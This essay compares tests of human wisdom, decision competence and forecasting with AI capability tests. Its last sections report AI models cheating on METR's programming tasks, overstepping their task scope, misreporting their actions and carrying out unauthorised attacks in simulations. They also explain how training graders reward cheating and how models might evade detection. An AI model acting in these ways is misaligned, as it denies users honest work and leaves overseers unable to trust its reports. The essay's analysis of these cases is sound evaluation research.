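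Their paper *A route to well-being* (2013) compared wise reasoning with intelligence. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and brooded less, though these associations were modest, at about 0.17 for life satisfaction and 0.33 for less brooding. Intelligence had no association with well-being. Wise reasoning was only weakly related to intelligence in these data, correlating at 0.25 with vocabulary, 0.01 with memory for digits and −0.25 with mental speed. The correlation with speed was negative because older people were slower and tended to reason more wisely.

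This is fairly good evidence that Grossmann's interviews measure something that intelligence tests miss, but weaker evidence that they measure judgement. Agreeable people also got higher scores, and people who are content may find it easier to be generous to both sides of a quarrel. Good judgement also doesn't always make people happy. A woman who reports her employer for fraud may be right and still spend a miserable year in court. The result also depends on the measure. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes a study by Mickler and Staudinger that found no correlation between well-being and wisdom about oneself.

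People may also reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Those who imagined the friend's problem reasoned more wisely, but the difference disappeared when people looked at their own problem as an outsider would.

### Who decides which answers are wise?

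Scores on wisdom tests depend on the opinions of researchers and raters, whereas an arithmetic problem has a right answer whatever the examiner thinks. Grossmann checked his scores by asking 141 wisdom researchers and professionals to rank some of the answers. They generally preferred the high-scoring answers, but showed no clear preference among the answers to a story about a conflict between spouses.

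Raters also have to understand the criteria in the same way. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* describes a study that used Chinese criteria for wisdom, including "spirituality of disengagement". The student raters didn't agree well enough on this criterion, so the researchers replaced them with a psychology professor and an editor, who did. The new raters may have understood the idea better, but their agreement doesn't show that their ratings were right.

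Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by finding out what they agree on. *Wisdom in the digital age* describes a survey of wisdom researchers by Grossmann and colleagues, who found that most definitions include moral aspirations and certain kinds of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge and considering several points of view. But people who choose to study wisdom may share values as well as knowledge. They may, for instance, like compromise more than they should. Looking for a middle course is not wise when a husband hits his wife.

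Wisdom tests also agree poorly with one another. *How to measure wisdom* compared the Berlin test with three questionnaires, using 47 people whom others had nominated as wise and 123 people for comparison. The nominees tended to score higher on all four measures, but most correlations between the measures were only in the 0.20s. One questionnaire did correlate above 0.50 with the other two questionnaires. At a correlation of 0.25, about 30% of people who score two standard deviations above average on one test would score below average on the other. Two intelligence tests, by contrast, often correlate above 0.7.

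### Decision-making competence

Decision researchers avoid some of the disagreement about wisdom by testing narrower principles. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, combined seven tasks in one score. Later studies usually use these six:

| Task | What a good answer requires |
|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | Choosing the option that a given rule picks out |
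| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring money that nobody can get back |
| Resistance to framing | Giving the same answer when only the wording changes |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that fit together |
| Recognising social norms | Knowing what one's peers think of acts such as stealing |
| Under- and overconfidence | Being about as confident as one is accurate |

*Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) gives examples of test problems. In one, Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating for picture, sound, programming and reliability. The correct choice among the five players is the one rated 4, 4, 2 and 4, which averages 3.5. In a sunk-cost problem, you have paid $100 towards a $200 ring when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. You can't get your $100 back, but you should still buy the second ring,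 because it costs $90 and paying off the first would cost another $100.

Unlike the problem about the ring, Lisa's problem resembles a question on an intelligence test. As one might expect, scores for applying decision rules correlate more strongly with reasoning ability than scores for resisting sunk costs do. Older people do worse than younger people at applying rules but better at ignoring sunk costs, perhaps because they have learnt to worry less about losses.

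Scores on the tasks correlate only weakly with one another. *cashing out cognitive biases as behavior*, a LessWrong post about the research, reports that most of the correlations in the 2007 study were between 0 and 0.3, and the highest was 0.43. As with Stanovich's rationality test, a total score can still be more informative than its parts. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) compared the scores of 146 people at ages 19 and 30. The two scores correlated even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, although some parts of the version for nineteen-year-olds were very unreliable. That version had only two questions about sunk costs, and people's answers to one hardly predicted their answers to the other.

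### Do good test-takers make fewer bad decisions?

The researchers tested whether the competence score predicts anything outside the laboratory. They asked 360 people in Pittsburgh, aged 18 to 88, about bad outcomes in the previous ten years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. They counted only the outcomes each person could have experienced, so someone who never flew got no credit for never missing a flight.

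People with higher competence scores reported fewer bad outcomes. The LessWrong post gives a correlation of 0.29, so if two people were chosen at random, the one with the higher score would have the better record about 59% of the time. According to Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, some relation remained after they controlled for reasoning ability, reading ability, social status and demographic differences. So the score predicts something about people's lives that intelligence tests miss, though not strongly.

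Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, looked at 41 outcomes separately. The table shows six of them, with participants divided into halves by competence score.

| Outcome | Lower half | Higher half |
|---|---|---|
| Had electricity, gas, water or cable cut off for not paying on time | 27.9% | 4.6% |
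| Had to leave a rented home before the lease ended | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Missed a flight | 14.7% | 7.3% |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Had more than $5,000 of credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% |
| Got lost for more than ten minutes while driving | 60.5% | 70.6% |

Many of these outcomes may have more to do with money than with judgement. A nurse with savings can forget a bill without losing her electricity, while a cleaner who plans carefully may be unable to pay hers. When Parker and colleagues adjusted for age and social status, the relation between competence and the overall record fell from 0.26 to 0.15, and the relation with bankruptcy nearly disappeared. They estimated social status from the organisations through which they recruited participants, so the remaining relation may partly reflect income.

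Some of the outcomes are also weak evidence of a bad decision. Divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage, and people with good incomes may have more card debt because banks lend them more. One commenter on the LessWrong post makes a similar point about missed flights, repeating the old saying that people who never miss a plane spend too much time at airports.

The competence test measures little of how people choose their goals. The man who wants to ruin his neighbour could get full marks for ignoring sunk costs and applying decision rules. He could even do well on the task about social norms, because it only requires him to know what other people think of his behaviour.

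### How to score a forecast

Forecasting researchers can check people's answers against what happens, so they don't need raters to decide which answers are wise. They usually use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *p*, she scores (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Her Brier score is the average over all her forecasts, and a lower score is better.

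Suppose there are ten events, seven of which happen, and a forecaster gives the same probability for all of them:

| Probability she gives | Score for each event that happens | Score for each event that doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 90% each time scores no better than one who always says 50%. She favours the right outcome seven times, but her three mistakes hurt her score badly because she was so confident. The best probability to give every time is 70%, the proportion of events that happened. A forecaster whose probabilities match the proportions like this is well calibrated. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating, because someone who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

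Calibration isn't enough to make someone a good forecaster. Suppose seven of ten events happen, and a forecaster gives all ten the same probability *p*. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21. If she is perfectly calibrated, she says 70% and the first term is zero, but the 0.21 remains because she hasn't distinguished the events that will happen from those that won't. A second forecaster says 100% for five of the events, all of which happen, and 40% for the other five, two of which happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.12 because he knows more about which events to expect.

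### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from experts who commented or advised on politics and economics. He asked 284 of them for more than 80,000 forecasts, including whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Most of the experts had postgraduate degrees, but they often struggled to do better than simple statistical rules, or even than giving every outcome the same probability. They were hardly more accurate about their own specialisms than about other subjects. How they thought mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling experts who explained everything with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who combined many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs were more overconfident than the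 foxes.

This counts against the idea that education and expertise bring good political judgement. But Tetlock didn't compare these experts with a random sample of the population, so his study can't show how much intelligence helps.

### The Good Judgment Project

A later tournament gave a better answer. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency invited university teams to forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* notes that the project had no statistical models for most of the questions, so it relied on volunteers' forecasts.

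Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. The volunteers' average Brier score was about 0.15 on the scale used above, compared with about 0.27 for giving every possible answer the same probability.

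The same people tended to do well throughout. After the first 25 questions, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the best group remained clearly more accurate for the rest of the tournament. Unlike Berlin, who picked his statesmen after they had succeeded, the researchers tested these forecasters on new questions, so luck is a poor explanation of the difference.

The table shows how strongly various things correlated with accuracy. Positive numbers mean better forecasts.

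| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Updating has the highest correlation partly because later forecasts are easier. Someone who revises her forecast about Assad in the last week of January has more information than someone who forecast in November. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared and the other relations remained strong. The evidence for teams and training is better because the researchers assigned people to them at random. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6%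 to 11%.

The correlation of 0.22 probably underestimates how much intelligence helps in the population as a whole, because the volunteers varied less in intelligence than the population does, a problem known as range restriction. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and they did about as well on the cognitive reflection test as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The small correlation for open-mindedness may have a similar cause, since most volunteers described themselves as very open-minded. These self-descriptions may also be a poor measure, because people who never question their own opinions may not be aware of it.

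Practice seems to have made intelligence less important for accuracy. Scores on a test of abstract puzzles correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only at 0.10 on the last 50. Forecasters could see their scores whenever a question closed, so the less able ones could learn from their mistakes. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the differences in accuracy. Adding teams, training, updating and time spent raised this to about 41%. These results support a modest version of the good-use claim for beliefs about the near future, but someone choosing an adviser would learn more from the adviser's forecasting record than from the adviser's IQ.

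A useful forecasting record requires many questions and many people. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, English public health staff made predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic. Seventeen people took part in the first tournament and nine of them in the second, and their results in the first hardly predicted their results in the second. With so few people, this could mean that the nine didn't differ much in skill or that chance hid the differences.

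### Coaching, and what the scores leave out

Anyone who knows how a wisdom test works can prepare for it. A candidate for a senior job could read Grossmann's criteria and remember to say that things may change, that the other side has a point and that she might be wrong. UBC Sauder, a business school in Vancouver, publishes the decision-making competence test with its scoring key, so she could memorise those answers too. This would be a problem if employers used the tests to choose directors, but it matters little when the people taking them are volunteers with no reason to cheat.

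A school history course that discussed the decisions of historical figures raised pupils' scores for decision-making competence. Some pupils may have learnt to decide better, though others may only have learnt the right answers to the test.

Forecasting is harder to coach in this way because nobody has the answers when the test begins. People can still raise their scores without improving their judgement by choosing easy questions, so Mellers and her colleagues compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. A prize for first place can also reward exaggeration, because bold guesses make a forecaster more likely to come first as well as more likely to come last.

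Forecasters also need questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon. The tournament's questions stayed open for 109 days on average, so we can learn little from them about the judgement of a minister whose pension reform will take thirty years to succeed or fail. Even a perfect forecasting record would show only how accurate her beliefs were. If Kennedy's advisers had kept Brier scores, he might have learnt whose predictions of a Cuban uprising to distrust, but he could not have used the scores to decide whether Senator Fulbright was right that invading Cuba would be morally wrong.

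## Do tests of AI capability show whether a system will use it well?

Researchers mostly test AI systems on tasks with a fixed standard of success. A program has to pass a set of checks, or an answer has to match the correct one. Even in ARC-AGI-3's games, which come without instructions, the designers chose what counts as winning. Such tests measure capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions. Combining many tests in one index makes the score more reliable, but the index still can't measure anything that all the tests leave out.

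Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with software, to find out why its invoices go out late. The agent may program very well and still do the job badly. It may misread the records without noticing, find the cause but then rewrite the payment system without being asked, or spend a week speeding up a step that takes two minutes. High scores on programming tests are good evidence of its programming skill but weak evidence that it will avoid these mistakes.

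### Knowing when one is wrong

Igor Grossmann, who studied how people reason about social conflicts, also helped develop a proposal for wise AI, *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from problems that analysis alone can't solve. Two values may have no common scale, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the situation may be unlike anything the person has met before. People manage such problems with rules of thumb, such as "put family first", and by imagining how events might unfold.

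These strategies often conflict. A leading cardiologist may not know whether to trust her own opinion or that of a junior colleague who knows the patient better. She needs ways to manage her strategies, such as recognising what she doesn't know, looking for missing facts and checking whether her usual rule is about to produce an absurd result. Johnson and colleagues call this metacognition and argue that AI systems are especially bad at it. For example, such systems often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. The researchers argue that better metacognition would make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

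The weakest part of the case for metacognition is the argument that it makes AI safer. Metacognition helps a system pursue its goals, good or bad, and a swindler who can tell when his victim has stopped believing him is more dangerous than one who can't. Johnson and colleagues point out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But the two may go together in people for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as how children grow up.

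The claim that AI systems are bad at metacognition is easier to check. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested whether language models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They gave three models 10,000 to 20,000 sentences for each of three tasks, and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each sentence. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed.

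Mistakes are easier to recognise when the task itself is easy, so a fair measure has to allow for how well the model does the task. Psychologists measure this with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. If a model detects 84% of the missing words and wrongly reports one in 16% of the complete sentences, its d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Servajean and Servajean then calculated the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing this by the model's actual d′ gives the share of the available information that the model used in its ratings:

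| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 86% | 69% | 90% |
| Spoken or written | 87% | 65% | 77% |
| Missing "the" | 83% | 71% | 69% |

In all three models, confidence therefore tracked accuracy substantially but imperfectly. The models were almost equally good at telling positive sentences from negative ones, with a d′ between 3.24 and 3.27, so they would have scored about the same on an ordinary capability test. But the confidence ratings from Mistral's model would have been a better guide to which answers a user should check than those from DeepSeek's.

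The measure doesn't cover calibration. A model that was 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one would separate the two perfectly, but its user would still trust far too many wrong answers. Judging one sentence is also much simpler than judging a plan.

### Acting on doubt

Recognising a doubtful answer is useful only if the system then behaves differently. Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became much more reluctant to give that answer. On the task about speech and writing, their figures imply that it gave the risky answer wrongly about 1% of the time, compared with 10% without the warning. It also withheld the answer in about half the cases where it was correct, up from 15%. This assumes its ability to tell speech from writing stayed the same.

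*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for 16 models, most of them older than GPT-5. Wang identified each model's weak subjects, then gave it two-part tasks where it could answer by itself, use a tool or ask for human review. The average model answered alone and got it wrong in 60% of the parts that fell in its weak subjects. Showing the models their own accuracy scores made no significant difference. When an outside program used the scores to decide what a model could do alone, the figure fell to 14%.

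Some of this improvement follows automatically from the scoring, because Wang didn't count passing a question on as a failure. A system that passed every question on would have had no failures. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives the reduction as 76% in some places and 62% in others.

The two results are compatible. GPT-5 responded to a warning about a particular answer, whereas Wang's models had to infer what their scores implied for the current task. People show a similar pattern, since ability seems to help them set their beliefs aside mainly when they are instructed to.

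### Keeping to the task

In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of a capability test so often that METR (2026), the research organisation that ran it, couldn't settle on a score. The test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

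By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the problem. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends enormously on what to do with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
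| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts twenty long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on ten and fails at four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the ten runs with cheating gives six successes in the remaining ten, or 60%, but halves the data. For Sol, excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

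METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who wants to know how much acceptable work the model will do. But the score then mixes skill with conduct, because a model that cheats on a task gets the same score whether or not it could have solved it honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the score may partly depend on that wording.

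A lower rate of cheating in a later model would be hard to interpret too, because the model might be more honest or might have learnt to avoid detection. METR says it couldn't tell which without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

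Three months later, OpenAI cited similar conduct when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. She also criticised how it reported its work to users. In some tests it went beyond its task without checking back, or described its actions inaccurately. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original newspaper report didn't name the evaluations.

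One improvement in the new model was that it was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A system that gives up fails the task, so persistence should raise its score on most capability tests. If persistence also makes it more likely to overstep, its scores could rise while its conduct gets worse. But the public evidence for this is mainly Jain's remarks, which don't show how large either change was.

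### Choosing what is worth doing

A researcher has to decide which ideas to test, what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI agents can do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days to answer each question and write a paper good enough for such a conference. It had access to the web, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

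The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review a conference submission:

| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both reviewers clearly rejected the work, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help. The agents understood the questions, and their early ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

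The agents had instructions to send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their results, though they needed better experiments. This resembles Wang's finding that information about a weakness is not enough to change what a model does.

This result calls for caution because it comes from only two papers, and because the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous reviewing isn't very consistent either, though. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice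 of model and software probably doesn't explain them. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

The study compares the agents with a standard for publication, so it does not show how well a person new to the question would do in six days. The agents also got their questions from people. They had to choose good ways to answer a question that somebody already thought worthwhile, which is only part of judging what is worth doing.

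### Attempts to build broader tests

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes replacing a single score with a profile. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the profile would show what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier proposed a single universal measure of intelligence with Marcus Hutter.

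A profile could show that a system reasons better than 99% of people but monitors its own reasoning worse than most. Nobody can yet fill in the whole profile, because Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, which they think need separate tests. Even a complete profile might therefore have missed the overstepping that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

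*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests that these gaps arise because AI systems are weakest at abilities that leave few traces in their training data, such as noticing one's own mistakes, changing strategy and understanding other people's feelings. Few of the tests that leading companies report for new models cover these abilities, so the weaknesses often go unnoticed. When Mineault and colleagues asked several models for an app to practise simple chess endings, the models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions, even though the program already contained a chess library that could have checked them.

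They also compared two of METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that a system completes 80% and 50% of the time. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon has stayed near 0.2 since GPT-4, while the 50% horizon has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people the ratio is 0.04. If a system had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the ratio would be about 0.32, because ln(1/0.8) ÷ ln 2 = 0.32. A smaller ratio means that the risk per minute is lower on longer tasks, perhaps because the system notices and repairs its mistakes.

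The difference matters most for long projects. We can estimate its effect with a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how survival falls over time. If a system completes tasks of a given length half the time, its chance of completing one ten times as long is 0.1% with a ratio of 0.32, about 3% with 0.2 and about 21% with 0.04. Mineault and colleagues conclude that newer models make fewer mistakes per step but haven't become better at recovering from them. The comparison with people is less certain. If some people can't do a task at all and others find it easy, most failures will come early, which would lower the human ratio even if nobody corrected any mistakes.

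*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, October 2026) proposes scoring everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. Two agents may complete the same number of tasks but fail others for different reasons, one because it forgets earlier facts and the other because it keeps repeating a command that doesn't work. Testers could insert an error into a tool's output to see whether the agent changes its plan, or give it an impossible task to see whether it notices. The paper leaves the benchmark itself to future work.

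Some tests of moral judgement already exist. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) published more than 130,000 examples that test, among other things, whether a model can recognise plainly wrong actions. In *MoReBench*, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) scored models' reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas against criteria written by experts. Models' results on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict their scores on the dilemmas, which is some evidence that moral reasoning is a separate ability in language models.

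Johnson and colleagues suggest testing wisdom in a similar way, using new versions of the dilemmas psychologists give people. Like wisdom tests for people, these depend on the raters' opinions and are open to coaching. A model may also write a thoughtful essay about respecting a client's wishes and then ignore them when it has a task to finish. Johnson and colleagues accept that no advance test can replace real-world experience, and recommend introducing such systems slowly.

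### Is training to blame?

Sol's cheating may have had more to do with the incentives in its training than with poor judgement. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever earns a high grade. Suppose a model can pass 60% of its training tasks by honest work and 90% by cheating. If the grader checks only the result, training will favour cheating. If the grader catches a proportion *q* of the cheating and gives it no credit, cheating will earn credit 0.9 × (1 − *q*) of the time. Honest work will then earn credit more often only if the grader catches more than a third of the cheating.

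Some evidence suggests that changes in training can improve conduct. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and describes improvements to its training data and to the grading during reinforcement learning. Astra was also more capable than Sol, so capability and good conduct can improve together. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two results may come from different situations, but they make it hard to say that either model behaves better overall.

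If training incentives cause models to cheat, we shouldn't describe the cheating as a lack of intelligence. An employee who manipulates a bonus scheme may understand it perfectly well. But capability scores wouldn't predict conduct any better, because two equally capable models could behave very differently if their developers graded them differently. A buyer would need to know how a model was graded in training as well as its capability score.

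### Will more capable systems know their limits better?

Calibration and forecasting are partly skills, so they may improve as models become more capable. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In October 2025 results from ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, GPT-4 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131 and the later GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, where lower is better. The best human forecasters scored 0.081. The improvement between models is good evidence for part of the good-use claim, because more accurate beliefs should improve many decisions.

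Training that makes a model more useful can also damage its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training but much less so after the further training that made it a more useful assistant.

In *Position*, Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) want developers to build metacognition into AI systems. They consider the objection that a system could instead produce many answers, check them afterwards and keep the best. They reply that this wastes computation and may be too slow when safety depends on a quick response. It also requires a reliable way to recognise the best answer. A programmer can often run a program to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test of whether a research question is worth spending six days on. Recognising a bad answer also doesn't supply a better one,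 as happened with the agents that kept adding caveats to their papers.

### People are hired on ability tests too

Employers use ability tests to choose people, although the tests leave out most of judgement. The tests are useful even if the lower estimates of their correlation with job performance are right. Capability measures for AI have the same limitation, and it would be unreasonable to ignore them for that reason.

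But employers know how ability scores relate to later work because psychologists have followed many thousands of employees. Nobody has a comparable record for a model that is a few months old, and its successor may behave differently. Employers also rarely rely on a test alone. They ask for references and don't usually let a new clerk approve large payments in her first week. A company can likewise limit what an AI agent can do at first and extend its permissions as its record grows.

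Copies of a model are also more alike than employees are. If each of 1,000 clerks has a 1% chance of exceeding his authority when a certain kind of request arrives, about ten will. If 1,000 copies of one model share a weakness for that kind of request, nearly all of them may exceed their authority together. But what a company learns from watching one copy will also mostly apply to the others until the developer changes the model.
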